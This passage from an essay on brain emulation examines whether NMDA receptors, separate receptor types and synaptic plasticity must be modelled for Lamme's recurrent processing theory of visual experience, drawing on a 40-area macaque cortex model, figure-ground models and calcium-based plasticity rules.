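At the coarsest level, the neuron looks almost perfectly additive, although its firing depends entirely on triple coincidences. The coarser descriptions also carry less information, so part of the improvement comes from having less to explain. This weakens one possible argument for generic connections. Dehghani cites an analysis of mouse recordings in which direct dependence on a fairly small number of other neurons accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty in a neuron's output, but that could also be true of neurons with many NMDA spikes.

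Dehghani concludes that the right level of detail depends on what one wants to predict and what one plans to disturb. A simple unit fitted to V1 neurons' responses to uniform textures may predict those responses very well and still fail when a figure appears, because feedback then activates groups of tuft synapses that were rarely active together before. A builder would have to fit the unit to data that include figures, masks and changes in attention, and then test it on combinations missing from those data.

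## Comparing cortical models with and without separate receptors

Whether feedback activity builds up depends on how whole areas excite and inhibit one another, so a model of a single neuron can't show it. In a network model, a researcher can change the receptors in every area at once and rerun the same trial, which no drug allows. If the researcher also refits the other settings, the comparison comes close to meeting the removal criterion.

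Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) did this for 40 areas of macaque cortex in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. They wanted to explain conscious access as global workspace theory understands it, so they tried to reproduce activity in frontal and parietal cortex, which Lamme's theory doesn't require. Their work is still relevant here because they compared many mixes of AMPA and NMDA receptors rather than assuming one.

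### Where the NMDA assumption came from

Modelers gave feedback connections NMDA receptors before anyone had tested the idea in V1. In *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (2003), Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux simulated a chain of four stages, from early sensory cortex to association areas, with connections running both ways. To get activity that would outlast a brief stimulus, they assumed that the long-distance top-down connections work mainly through NMDA receptors, according to Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues in *A Connectome-Based Model of Conscious Access in Monkey Cortex* (2022), a preprint of the 40-area study.

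In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) found that a very brief stimulus excited only the two lowest stages of a four-stage network. A longer stimulus set off activity that spread to all four stages and then sustained itself. They called this sudden transition "ignition".

Self and colleagues tested the guess about NMDA receptors with APV in V1 nine years after the first model, and their results supported it. But the early models aren't evidence for the guess, because the modelers had built the slow feedback into them.

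### Setting the receptors by layer

Klatzmann and colleagues took their model's wiring from experiments in which researchers inject a tracer into one area of a monkey's cortex. Axon endings there absorb the tracer, which travels back along the axons to the cell bodies, so the labeled cells show which areas project to the injected one. Feedforward connections begin mostly in the superficial layers of the source area, and feedback connections mostly in the deep layers. The percentage of labeled cells in the superficial layers therefore measures how feedforward a connection is.

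The model gives each connection a superficial part and a deep part, and each part has its own receptor mix. In the supplement, Klatzmann and colleagues set the NMDA share at 0 for the superficial part and 0.8 for the deep part. The share for a whole connection is then 0.8 times the fraction of its neurons in deep layers. (LIP is an area of parietal cortex, and 9/46d is part of the prefrontal cortex.)

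| Connection | Neurons in superficial layers | Resulting NMDA share |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V2 (feedforward) | 72% | 22% |
| LIP to 9/46d (lateral) | 45% | 44% |
| LIP to V2 (feedback) | 4% | 77% |

Feedback current in the model is mostly AMPA current at its peak, although the last row could suggest that it is mostly NMDA current. For the same share, the model makes AMPA transmission ten times as strong as NMDA transmission, so a purely deep-layer connection starts with 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of AMPA current and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of NMDA current. But the AMPA current has a decay time of 2 milliseconds, and the NMDA current has one of 60. Multiplying strength by decay time gives the total current, which is 4 for AMPA and 48 for NMDA.

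Klatzmann and colleagues checked this by cutting every long-range connection except the one from LIP to V2 and stimulating LIP for 10 milliseconds. The peak AMPA current in V2 was more than five times the peak NMDA current.

The two parts of a connection also reach different cells. The model sends all of the superficial part to excitatory neurons, but it sends only 1.5% of the deep part to them and the rest to inhibitory neurons. In the connection from LIP to V2, only 4% of the projecting neurons lie in superficial layers. Under the published settings, these neurons still supply about nine-tenths of the initial excitation that V2's excitatory cells receive from LIP, all of it through AMPA receptors. The slow NMDA feedback mostly excites inhibitory cells, and overall it suppresses lower areas.

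### A detection trial

Each area has two populations of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. To start a trial, the researchers inject a weak current into one of the excitatory populations in V1 for 50 milliseconds. V1 fires roughly in proportion to the current and returns to baseline soon after the current stops. Meanwhile, activity spreads up through V2, V4 and LIP.

On some trials, firing in about 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, then jumps to about 40 spikes per second at around 200 milliseconds and stays there. On others, the same areas respond briefly or not at all, and end up firing at 5 spikes per second or less. The researchers count a trial as a detection if area 9/46d averages more than 15 spikes per second over the last half second. Near the threshold, identical currents produce both detections and misses, and the trials differ only in the model's random noise.

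Klatzmann and colleagues explain the jump with a simplified model of a single area, which has one excitatory population, one inhibitory population and no AMPA receptors. Without a stimulus, the model has two stable states, one with almost no NMDA channels open and one with about half open. The threshold between them is at about 20%. A stimulus temporarily removes the low state, so more channels open. If the share of open channels has passed the threshold when the stimulus ends, it keeps rising to the high state. Otherwise it falls back to the low one.

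This account doesn't depend on anything specific to NMDA receptors. Any excitatory loop can have two stable states if it is strong enough and its excitation eventually levels off. NMDA receptors might change how quickly activity reaches the tipping point and how steady the high state is.

### Changing the mix between areas

To find out which receptors the long-range connections need, Klatzmann and colleagues varied four settings together: the NMDA share and the proportion of excitatory targets, each for the superficial and deep parts. They gave every version of the model a strong 50-millisecond stimulus and sorted the results into three groups. In some versions, activity died away everywhere. In others, the whole cortex, including V1, stayed active. Only the third group reproduced the activity seen in monkeys during detection experiments, with a brief response in sensory areas and lasting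 activity in association areas.

To get this third pattern, the superficial part had to reach mainly excitatory cells, mostly through AMPA receptors. The deep part had to reach both excitatory and inhibitory cells, with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors. Largely the same mixes gave realistic timing, with ignition 130 to 200 milliseconds after the stimulus.

In the preprint, Klatzmann and colleagues report that ignition soon became unrealistically late as they raised the NMDA share of feedforward excitation, as expected if slow currents carry a signal through many areas in turn.

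Replacing NMDA with AMPA in the feedback connections unexpectedly delayed ignition too, even though AMPA is the faster receptor. The delay comes from the inhibitory neurons. When the first wave reaches V4, areas above it begin to respond and send feedback to V4's inhibitory neurons. If that feedback arrives through AMPA receptors, inhibition rises almost at once and cuts off V4's response before V4 has passed on much of the signal. If it arrives through NMDA receptors, inhibition grows slowly enough for V4 to pass the signal on first.

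NMDA receptors help in this model by holding back inhibition. In figure-ground modulation, they seem to play a very different role, increasing the firing of neurons that are already active. Even if the result is correct, it therefore does little to explain why APV weakens the modulation in V1.

The search partly satisfies the removal criterion, because the researchers varied the cell targets along with the receptors and so gave each mix a chance to succeed under different conditions. The preprint also reports that the realistic pattern occupied more of the searched range as the NMDA share of feedback rose. This suggests that NMDA feedback makes the pattern robust and prompt but isn't required for it. A brain that has to work despite noise, damage and growth may need that robustness more than an emulation whose settings never drift does.

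The search also left out the most obvious substitute for the slow receptor, a conduction delay. The model has no axonal delays, although a generic connection can have one. Fast feedback that reached the inhibitory cells 20 or 30 milliseconds late might also let the first wave through, and a modeler would have to test that before calling the slow receptor necessary.

### The receptors within an area

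Local connections turned out to matter as much as long-range ones. In the standard version of the model, the NMDA share is 0.91 for excitatory connections within an area, higher than for feedback. The researchers then changed the local share and looked at how fast the frontal and parietal areas fired during the lasting activity:

| Local NMDA share | Lasting activity |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 173 spikes per second |
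| 0.8 | About 40 spikes per second |
| 1.0 | None |

The preprint, which used slightly different settings, includes an intermediate share of 0.5. At that share, firing was still far too fast, at 133 spikes per second in area 9/46d, and every area in the model stayed active.

The model's equations show why a low NMDA share leads to such high rates. A population's NMDA channels are 75% open when the neurons driving them fire at 40 spikes per second and 93% open at 173, so more than four times as much firing adds only about a quarter to the current. AMPA channels close so fast that only 14% are open at the lower rate and 41% at the higher one, so their current roughly triples. A loop that runs on NMDA receptors therefore soon stops gaining from extra firing and settles at a moderate rate, while one that runs on AMPA receptors keeps gaining until something else stops it. Saturation didn't seem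 essential for late activity in V1, but in this model it helps keep firing rates moderate.

The comparison isn't a fair test of removal, though. AMPA transmission is ten times stronger for the same share, so lowering the local NMDA share from 0.8 to 0.2 also nearly triples the initial strength of local excitation. This extra excitation could cause some of the excess firing. Klatzmann and colleagues don't report reducing the AMPA strengths to compensate, which would be the first step in refitting.

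An older study also gives reason to expect such refitting to be difficult. In *Synaptic Basis of Cortical Persistent Activity* (1999), Xiao-Jing Wang, who is also the senior researcher on the 40-area model, studied how a network of integrate-and-fire neurons can keep firing through a memory delay. He found that lasting activity at realistic rates, about 10 to 50 spikes per second, was usually stable only if the excitatory synapses were slow enough, as NMDA synapses are.

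Fast excitatory synapses cause trouble because they act more quickly than inhibition. Suppose a random burst makes the neurons fire a little more than usual. With AMPA receptors, they excite each other further within a couple of milliseconds. Inhibition takes longer, so it responds to the peak and pushes the firing down too far. If it silences the network for 20 milliseconds, the AMPA current is gone and nothing is left to restart the activity. An NMDA current with a 60-millisecond decay time would still have 72% of its strength, so the neurons would recover. A network with only fast excitatory synapses either oscillates or loses the memory partway through the delay, unless its neurons fire at much higher rates. *Plasticity of Persistent Activity and Its Constraints*, a 2020 review, concludes that a network with only AMPA receptors would need unrealistically high rates.

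This is a good argument for slow excitation in circuits that have to hold information in memory. It applies less well to V1 during figure-ground modulation, because the picture usually stays on the screen and the retina keeps supplying input. V1 neurons need to sustain an enhancement for a few hundred milliseconds on top of a response that would continue anyway. If a fluctuation briefly wipes out the enhancement, feedback can restore it because the figure is still there.

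The argument also doesn't require NMDA receptors to sustain activity alone. The 40-area model lost its lasting activity when local excitation was entirely NMDA, apparently because some fast excitation is needed to start the slow excitation. That fits the prefrontal recordings of van Vugt and colleagues, in which drugs that blocked either AMPA or NMDA receptors reduced firing during the memory period.

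Klatzmann and colleagues therefore predict that the NMDA share is lowest at feedforward synapses between areas, higher at feedback synapses, and highest at synapses between neighboring neurons in the same area. The slice measurements described earlier would test this prediction. If it is right, a builder who includes slow currents only at feedback connections will have left them out of the local synapses, where the NMDA share is highest.

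### More NMDA in sensory areas

The model also predicts that the NMDA share of an area's total excitation falls from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top (*r* = −0.71 across the 40 areas). One might expect the opposite, with NMDA receptors relatively more common in prefrontal cortex, because prefrontal cortex holds memories while V1 responds quickly to whatever is in view.

The gradient arises because an area near the bottom of the hierarchy has many areas above it and few below, so most of its long-range input is feedback, which the model gives a high NMDA share. An area near the top receives mostly feedforward input. The versions of the model that failed to behave realistically showed the opposite trend, so the gradient distinguishes the successful mixes from the others.

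The team checked the prediction against receptor counts in thin sections of frozen macaque brain, using autoradiography. They soaked the sections in a radioactive substance that binds to one type of receptor, then laid them against film, which darkened most where the receptors were densest. They divided by the number of neurons to get the receptors per neuron in 109 regions. NMDA and AMPA receptors both became more common toward the top of the hierarchy, but AMPA receptors increased more steeply, so the NMDA share fell. The correlation was even stronger than in the model (*r* = −0.81).

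That agreement is impressive, but the prediction wasn't blind. Other researchers had already reported the same trend in the human brain, and the preprint mentions those reports in its introduction. Autoradiography also averages over all the layers of an area, and it can't distinguish feedback synapses from local ones, excitatory cells from inhibitory ones, or receptors at synapses from those outside them. A high NMDA share in V1 could therefore mean that feedback synapses there are rich in NMDA receptors, or that all of V1's synapses are.

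Klatzmann and colleagues then put the measured values into the model. They left the receptor mix of the long-range connections unchanged and adjusted the local mix in each area until the area's total matched the data, apart from a constant difference that they attributed to connections missing from the model. Ignition still occurred, so the measured gradient is compatible with their long-range mix. This can't show that the mix is correct, because they held it fixed.

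The 2020 review cites evidence that the slow GluN2B subunit is most common in prefrontal cortex, so V1 may have relatively more NMDA receptors, but faster ones. The gradient therefore doesn't mean that V1 has slower excitation than prefrontal cortex. The model can't represent this difference in receptor speed because it uses the same 60-millisecond decay time everywhere. A builder who set decay times from the receptor ratio alone might wrongly make excitation slower in V1 than in prefrontal cortex.

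### What ignition leaves out

Under recurrent processing theory, the larger problem is that ignition belongs to Lamme's stage 4, whereas he places experience at stage 3. In the model, V1's late activity barely differs between detections and misses. A follower of Lamme could say that both kinds of trial might involve experience, if the visual areas exchanged signals in both, and that only the detections led to access.

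The model couldn't show figure-ground modulation in any case. Its V1 has just two excitatory populations to represent the entire visual field. It has no layers, and no horizontal connections between neurons with neighboring receptive fields, so nothing in it corresponds to the middle or the border of a square. When the higher areas ignite, their feedback also tends to suppress activity in the lower ones, whereas figure-ground modulation enhances it.

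The earlier workspace model of Dehaene and colleagues was closer to Lamme in this respect, because its higher stages excited the sensory neurons and kept them active after the stimulus ended. Klatzmann and colleagues changed this because many recordings show little lasting activity in early sensory cortex. They suggest that feedback might excite sensory neurons selectively when a task demands fine visual detail, but their published model doesn't include this.

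The model's treatment of receptors is also coarse. For each population, it tracks the average fraction of NMDA channels and the average fraction of AMPA channels that the population's firing has opened. Each current is the corresponding fraction multiplied by a fixed strength. The currents don't depend on the receiving neurons' voltage, so the model has no magnesium block and no NMDA spikes. Its results would be the same if "NMDA" were relabeled "slow excitation".

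The model is therefore evidence for giving a cortical network both fast and slow excitation, in proportions that differ between pathways. A generic connection has no slow component, so under the removal criterion the model counts against using generic connections, at least for ignition. It is not evidence for including voltage dependence, subunits or any finer detail.

### Figure-ground models with generic connections

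Models built to separate figures from backgrounds usually leave receptor types out. One of them, *Hierarchical representation of shapes in visual cortex*, shows how much generic feedback can do. At each point on an edge, it has a group of V2 cells that stand for the different sides on which the figure might lie. The activity *R* of each cell changes according to

d*R*/d*t* = −*R* + *β*(*b* + *h*) − *R* · Σ*R*

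where *b* is the evidence for an edge at the right angle, *h* is a constant background input, *β* is a weight, and Σ*R* is the total activity of all the cells in the group. When the activity stops changing, *R* = *β*(*b* + *h*) / (1 + Σ*R*), so the cells compete, and each one fires less when the group as a whole fires more.

At first every direction is equally likely. Evidence about the edge's orientation rules out all but two, one on each side of the edge. The edge looks the same from both sides, so it isn't enough to determine which direction is right. Cells in the model's temporal cortex combine evidence from the whole shape, such as its corners and curves, and their feedback to V2 makes one of the two more likely. Without that feedback the model can't reliably distinguish figure from ground.

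One network organizes a scene through recurrent processing, using only weights and simple competition. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation* (Layton, Mingolla and Yazdanbakhsh, 2014) describes a model that also depends on feedback. The model uses the variety of receptive-field sizes and positions in higher areas to raise activity inside a figure and lower it outside. These models are strong evidence that separate receptor types aren't needed to *compute* which side of an edge belongs to the figure.

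*Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* presents a model that separates figures from backgrounds without feedback. In *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*, feedback strengthens a separation that feedforward processing has already made. Under recurrent processing theory, a purely feedforward network has no experience, so labeling figure and ground correctly isn't enough to satisfy the removal criterion. The emulation also has to reproduce the late activity that produces the label in the brain, including when it starts, where it spreads and how long it lasts.

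Generic models have more difficulty with this. In the equation above, every cell moves toward its new level at the same pace, whichever input is driving it. A modeler can rescale time to match one delay, but the same scale then has to fit the others. In V1, border ownership can appear sooner than the enhancement of the figure. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel* reports that this enhancement begins 30 to 40 milliseconds after the first response, though the measurements mentioned earlier put it somewhat later. Different path lengths could explain the gap without any slow receptor, but a model would have to show that they produce the right delays in milliseconds.

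It is even harder to explain why some border-ownership cells in V2 go on signaling the side of a figure for up to a second after the picture has stopped providing that information. *Modeling the Time-Course of Responses for the Border Ownership Selectivity* describes a model that represents neurons by their firing rates and leaves out receptor types. The paper suggests that the slow decay of NMDA currents, which it puts at 50 to 250 milliseconds, may account for what the model misses. Even at 250 milliseconds, less than 2% of a current is left after a second, so NMDA receptors alone can't explain the persistence. A loop has to renew the activity, and NMDA receptors might make that loop steadier, as they do in Wang's networks.

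Generic models, which have only one kind of excitatory connection, can't reproduce the receptor-specific drug results on their own because they have no separate NMDA and AMPA receptors for APV and CNQX to block. A modeler can imitate APV by weakening the feedback weights and CNQX by weakening the feedforward weights. But she has to decide in advance which weights each drug affects, so the model can't explain the pattern that Self and colleagues found, even if it fits.

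Most of these models differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what receptors contribute. The figure-ground models leave out separate receptors, and the 40-area model, which includes them, does not simulate figures. A better comparison would use three versions of one figure-ground network with real conduction delays: one with generic connections, one with a fast and a slow current, and one in which the slow current also depends on voltage. The modeler would refit each version to the same V1 recordings, then test it on masked figures and the depth displays described earlier. If the generic version matched the timing as well as the others did, almost the only reasons left to model receptors in V1 would be to capture learning and the cortex's response to drugs.

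## Deciding whether synaptic plasticity must run

Under the plasticity reading of Lamme's theory, visual experience requires feedback to trigger changes in synapses as well as late activity in V1. A network with generic connections could reproduce that activity without meeting this requirement. On this reading, an emulation whose connection strengths never change has no visual experience, however closely its activity matches a brain's. Lamme links consciousness to learning, but his argument supports the requirement less well than it might seem to.

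### Lamme's argument from recurrence to learning

The argument in Lamme's 2006 article has five steps:

1. During recurrent processing, connected neurons are active at the same time.
2. This satisfies Hebb's rule, which says that a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together.
3. Recurrent processing therefore triggers synaptic plasticity, the basis of learning and memory.
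4. The feedforward sweep doesn't, so a stimulus that evokes only a sweep has no lasting effect on the brain.
5. If consciousness is recurrent processing, then "we need consciousness to learn".

NMDA receptors are involved in the third step. Their magnesium block lets them detect the coincidence that Hebb's rule requires. Part of the current they pass is calcium, which starts the chemistry that changes the synapse. Lamme repeated the argument in 2010 in *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness*.

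The fourth step is the weakest. Lamme says that each level of the visual system needs only about 10 milliseconds to process a new image, so a V1 neuron typically fires about 10 milliseconds before the V2 neuron it excites. In slices of cortex, repeatedly making one neuron fire 10 milliseconds before another is a standard way to strengthen the synapse between them. The feedforward sweep therefore satisfies Hebb's rule too. Recurrent processing probably produces many more coincidences, because it keeps both neurons firing for hundreds of milliseconds, but the difference is only one of degree.

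Even if all five steps hold, they show only that learning requires consciousness. They leave open whether consciousness requires learning, which is what an emulation builder wants to know.

Lamme's later work makes plasticity look even more like a consequence of conscious processing. In *The impact of conscious vision on the brain*, he proposes that conscious representations trigger learning that makes them less dependent on consciousness. When the brain often meets the same visual problem, it builds dedicated connections that solve it unconsciously in milliseconds. He cites evidence that the connections involved in grouping are also involved in learning. For example, horizontal connections sprout new branches after a long loss of input, and people get better at separating textures with practice.

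Under this proposal, an emulation with fixed connections could never build the shortcut, so it would have to work through a familiar problem by recurrent processing every time. If Lamme is right, it would stay conscious of things that a normal brain learns to handle unconsciously.

### How calcium changes a synapse

Calcium can either strengthen or weaken a synapse. Tropea, Van Wart and Sur (2008) review how this works, mostly in rodents, in *Molecular mechanisms of experience-dependent plasticity in visual cortex*. Calcium activates enzymes called kinases, which attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and phosphatases, which remove them. Three kinases are critical for the changes that follow closing one of a young animal's eyes. Extra calcineurin, a phosphatase, prevents those changes.

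Strengthening a synapse usually adds AMPA receptors to it, and weakening it often removes them. In layers 2 and 3 of visual cortex, weakening instead depends on a signal that travels back to the axon terminal and acts on cannabinoid receptors there. Some kinases also signal to the cell nucleus, which changes gene activity.

This synaptic plasticity starts with NMDA receptors but mostly changes the AMPA current. An emulation could therefore copy the results of past learning as AMPA strengths, without NMDA receptors, as long as it never has to learn anything new.

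Experience can also alter the NMDA receptors themselves. Tropea and colleagues report that keeping animals in the dark lowers the ratio of GluN2A to GluN2B, and that returning them to the light reverses the change. The two subunits give the receptor different decay times, so a fixed emulation would keep the decay times set by the ratio the brain had when it was scanned.

### A calcium rule with two thresholds

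Graupner and Brunel (2012) reduced this chemistry to one equation in *Calcium-based plasticity model explains sensitivity of synaptic changes to spike pattern, rate, and dendritic location*. The equation describes the efficacy of a synapse, *ρ*, which ranges from 0 (weak) to 1 (strong):

*τ* · d*ρ*/d*t* = −*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)(0.5 − *ρ*) + *γ*ₚ(1 − *ρ*) · [*c* > *θ*ₚ] − *γ*_d *ρ* · [*c* > *θ*_d] + noise

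- *c* is the calcium concentration at the synapse. It jumps with each spike on either side and then decays.
- *θ*_d and *θ*ₚ are the thresholds for weakening (depression) and strengthening (potentiation). Each square bracket equals 1 while calcium is above that threshold and 0 otherwise.
- *γ*_d and *γ*ₚ set how strongly calcium pushes *ρ* down or up.
- *τ* is a slow time constant.
- The first term on the right makes *ρ* drift to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 if it is above, so the synapse settles into one of two stable states.

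Strengthening has a higher calcium threshold than weakening, so moderate calcium weakens the synapse. Above both thresholds, both processes act at once, and the synapse can strengthen because the strengthening process has the larger effect.

Graupner and Brunel fitted one version of the rule to recordings from slices of rat visual cortex. In that version, the calcium threshold for weakening the synapse, *θ*_d, is 1, and the threshold for strengthening it, *θ*ₚ, is 1.3. A spike in the sending neuron adds about 0.56 to the calcium, which has no effect by itself. A spike in the receiving neuron adds about 1.24, which weakens the synapse slightly. If the two jumps coincide, calcium reaches 1.80 and stays above the upper threshold for about 7 milliseconds. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sender, as it might in the feedforward sweep, calcium still peaks at about 1.68, so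 the sweep can also change the synapse.

One coincidence changes *ρ* very little, because *τ* is almost six minutes. If a weak synapse gets ten well-separated coincidences in one second, *ρ* rises on average from 0 to about 0.14. If nothing else happens, *ρ* then drifts back down over about ten minutes. The synapse needs about 86 coincidences to pass the midpoint and settle in the strong state, which takes nearly nine seconds at that rate.

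Living cortex probably changes more slowly than this, because the fluid around neurons contains less calcium in the brain than in a typical slice experiment. In *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels* (2020), Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues found that isolated pairs of spikes no longer strengthened hippocampal synapses when they lowered the calcium to a natural level. Strengthening returned when the neurons fired in bursts or the pairs came at a higher rate.

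Lasting synaptic change is too slow to make a stimulus visible. Figure-ground modulation appears within about 100 milliseconds, and people can report a picture within half a second. Calcium enters the cell quickly enough to coincide with the experience, but the synapse takes seconds to minutes to settle into a new state.

### Three emulations

Suppose a builder makes three emulations from the same scan, each with whatever slow currents and voltage dependence late activity turns out to need. The first has frozen weights. The second has short-term plasticity, which changes synapses for up to a few seconds. The third has both short-term and lasting plasticity.

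Each emulation views a textured square for one second. In the one whose connection strengths are frozen, activity spreads forward, feedback returns, and the neurons that respond to the inside of the square fire more. The scan already supplied the connection strengths that make this possible, and they don't need to change while the square is on the screen.

The second emulation might respond differently within that second, because real synapses run low on transmitter. Suppose each spike releases half of a synapse's available transmitter, and the supply recovers with a time constant of 800 milliseconds. If the axon fires every 50 milliseconds, the second spike has 53% of the effect of the first, the third has 31%, and the effect levels off at 11%. In an awake animal, background firing keeps many synapses partly depleted, so the fall would be smaller. But if a builder tunes fixed weights to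 match the first response, the later feedforward input may be too strong and could hide the feedback. Short-term plasticity may therefore be needed even on the organization reading, because it can affect the late activity itself.

Full plasticity makes almost no difference in the first second. A few values of *ρ* rise or fall slightly, but hardly any synapse gets enough coincidences to settle into a new state.

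After a day, the emulation with full plasticity differs sharply from the other two. If the builder shows each emulation a Mooney image in the morning and then the original photograph, the one with full plasticity can still recognize the object in the Mooney image that afternoon, as a person would. The frozen emulation will recognize it only while activity left over from the photograph continues, probably for seconds or minutes. The emulation with only short-term plasticity does little better, because its synapses soon recover.

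The first two can't form memories or improve with practice, so they are poor copies of a person. But they may still see each image as well in the evening as in the morning.

The third emulation has a different problem, because it may change in ways the original brain would not have. In young rodents, closing one eye for a day or two is enough to shift the responses of neurons in visual cortex toward the open eye. Tropea and colleagues argue that Hebb's rule can't explain the whole shift, and that each neuron must also adjust all its synapses together to preserve its total excitation. A builder who includes only a rule like Graupner and Brunel's would leave out this adjustment. If she also supplied poor visual input, the emulation's vision might slowly get worse.

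### Part of experience, consequence or capacity

Whether the frozen emulation sees depends on how plasticity relates to experience. There are three possibilities, and all three emulations in the table are assumed to have the right late activity.

| Role of lasting plasticity | Frozen weights | Short-term only | Full plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of experience | No experience | No experience | Experience while synapses are changing |
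| Consequence of experience | Experience, no learning | Experience, no lasting learning | Experience and learning |
| Capacity that must be present | No experience | No experience | Experience, even if no synapse changes |

The time scales are strong evidence against the first possibility, that a completed synaptic change is part of seeing. If it were, a person would have to wait several seconds to see a square, and would never see a picture too brief to leave a lasting trace.

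A defender could say that only the early steps of plasticity, such as calcium entering the cell, are part of experience. But in a frozen emulation, nothing would use the number representing calcium unless it also controlled a channel that affects firing. Lamme's entry in the table by Mudrik and colleagues commits him to functionalism, and a functionalist has no obvious reason to think that calculating an unused number could produce experience.

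The capacity view avoids the timing problem because the synapses don't have to change during the experience. But suppose a technician switches lasting plasticity off for one second, during which no synapse would have changed enough to alter a single spike, and then switches it back on. On the capacity view, visual experience stops and then returns, while the person goes on describing the scene without interruption. This case resembles Chalmers's switching argument and has the same limitation, since Lamme allows experience and report to diverge.

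The capacity view also fits integrated information theory better than it fits Lamme's theory. As Mudrik and colleagues summarize integrated information theory, inactive neurons can contribute to experience, and changing the connections can alter experience even if activity hardly changes, so what matters is partly what the system *could* do. For Lamme, the important neural feature is an actual exchange of signals. In the same debate, he said that a theory of conscious vision has to explain why experience is unified, why it goes beyond the physical stimulus, why knowing about an illusion doesn't remove it, and why seeing is so rich in detail. None of these obviously requires a synapse that can still change.

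*Learning to be conscious* (2019) gives plasticity a more basic role, proposing that consciousness results from continuous unconscious learning and plasticity. This is nearly the reverse of Lamme's view that conscious processing triggers learning. The proposal could mean that a brain has to learn to be conscious, in which case an emulation without plasticity might be conscious because the scanned brain had already done the learning. Or it could mean that consciousness ends when learning stops. Someone who holds the second view needs to explain how soon it ends, and why.

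I think the consequence view is the most plausible of the three for recurrent processing theory, mainly because it is the only one Lamme's argument supports.

### Experience when learning fails

People with severe amnesia seem to show that experience doesn't need plasticity. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Molaison forgot most new events within minutes for the rest of his life. He could still hold a conversation and describe what was in front of him, and hardly anyone doubts that he could see.

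However, his case is weak evidence about synapses in visual cortex. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, and with practice he got better at recognizing incomplete drawings, though he didn't remember practicing. Synapses outside the missing tissue must still have been changing. Amnesia shows that experience doesn't require lasting memories of events, but an emulation with frozen synapses would lack much more than Molaison did.

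Drugs that reach the cortex provide a better test. In *Pharmacological modulation of perceptual learning and associated cortical reorganization*, Dinse and colleagues (2003) stimulated a patch of skin on volunteers' fingertips for hours. This normally makes people better at telling two nearby points apart and enlarges the fingertip's representation in the cortex. Memantine blocked both effects.

*A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing* found that the same drug improved decoding of an illusory triangle. The two experiments suggest that an NMDA antagonist can stop perceptual learning without weakening late perceptual signals, and may even strengthen them. That would be hard to explain if lasting synaptic change were part of perception. But one experiment involved touch and the other vision, and nobody measured learning and late activity in the same people. A pill also leaves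 many NMDA receptors unblocked, so some calcium still entered the neurons. The results therefore count against a completed synaptic change being part of experience, but have little bearing on the capacity view.

The vivid experiences that volunteers describe after ketamine anesthesia are less useful here, because they had to remember them to describe them, so some learning must have survived along with the experience.

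To settle the question in an animal, researchers would have to block, throughout visual cortex, the steps that follow calcium entry, without changing the NMDA current. A drug that inhibits the necessary kinases could do this. If all perceptual learning stopped but figure-ground modulation stayed normal and the animal still detected figures as well as before, a defender of the plasticity reading would have to say that the animal detected the figures without consciously seeing them.

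### Learning from stimuli that people did not see

Researchers also study whether people can learn from stimuli they don't consciously see. If they can, Lamme's claim that we need consciousness to learn is false. That would weaken the link between plasticity and experience that makes the plasticity requirement attractive, though it wouldn't show that a frozen emulation can see.

Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki (2001) reported such learning in *Perceptual learning without perception*. Participants picked out letters from a stream at the center of a screen. Around the letters, most dots moved at random and a few moved together in one direction, too few for participants to tell which direction it was. After many sessions, participants were better at judging clearly visible motion, but only in that direction.

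Lamme cited this experiment in 2006 as support for his theory, since it seems to show that learning doesn't need attention or report. His main reply to cases like this is that the participants may have experienced the stimulus without attending to it or having cognitive access to it. If so, the experiment shows learning without access, which his theory allows.

In *Does perceptual learning require consciousness or attention?* (2013), Meuwese, Post, Scholte and Lamme tested this reply by showing people textured figures that they couldn't report. Some figures were masked, which on Lamme's account prevents people from experiencing them. Others were unmasked, but the participants were busy with another task, which on his account prevents only attention. A day later, brain responses and a detection task showed learning for the unattended figures but not for the masked ones. Detection improved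 only when participants received feedback on their performance, which suggests that they couldn't use what they had learned without it.

This is the best evidence for Lamme's reply. But he and global workspace theorists disagree about whether unattended figures produce experience, so someone who thinks they don't will conclude that people learned from figures they didn't consciously see. Masking also cuts short the activity a figure evokes, so it may have prevented learning by leaving too few coincidences, whether or not learning depends on experience.

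The reply works less well for the moving dots. Participants couldn't tell the direction of the weak motion even when that was their task, so lack of attention doesn't explain why they missed it. Lamme could say that they experienced faint motion without any access to it, but then almost any failure to see could count as a hidden experience.

A later experiment is harder still to reconcile with Lamme's view. In *Rewards evoke learning of unconsciously processed visual stimuli in adult humans*, Seitz, Kim and Watanabe (2009) showed participants striped patterns in one eye and flashed high-contrast patterns in the other, which kept the stripes invisible. The participants had gone without food and water, and they received drops of water when stripes of one orientation appeared. They later became better at discriminating that orientation. Lamme groups this kind of suppression with masking, as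 a disturbance of vision rather than attention, so by his classification the participants learned from something they didn't experience.

He could still say that the stripes evoked a little recurrent processing, enough to change synapses over many trials but too weak for experience. This reply is reasonable, since his 2006 definition requires strong enough interactions, but he would have to give up the claim that learning needs consciousness. Plasticity and experience would then both depend on recurrent activity, with a higher threshold for experience.

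The water drops also suggest that something besides recurrence controls learning. The brain responds to rewards by releasing transmitters such as dopamine, which can make synapses more likely to change. A builder who wants an emulation to learn as its original did will probably need to model these signals as well as calcium.

Lamme has proposed one test that doesn't depend on what people report. He predicted in 2006 that if plasticity accompanies experience, learning should follow the color people see rather than the wavelength that reaches the eye. The two can differ because the brain corrects for lighting, so a lemon looks yellow both at noon and under a reddish lamp. Researchers could repeatedly expose people to an unattended patch that always looks the same color while its wavelengths vary, then test whether they had learned the color or the wavelengths. Learning the color would fit his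 theory but wouldn't prove it, because the learning might take place in a higher area whose neurons already correct for lighting.

### Plasticity in detailed cortical models

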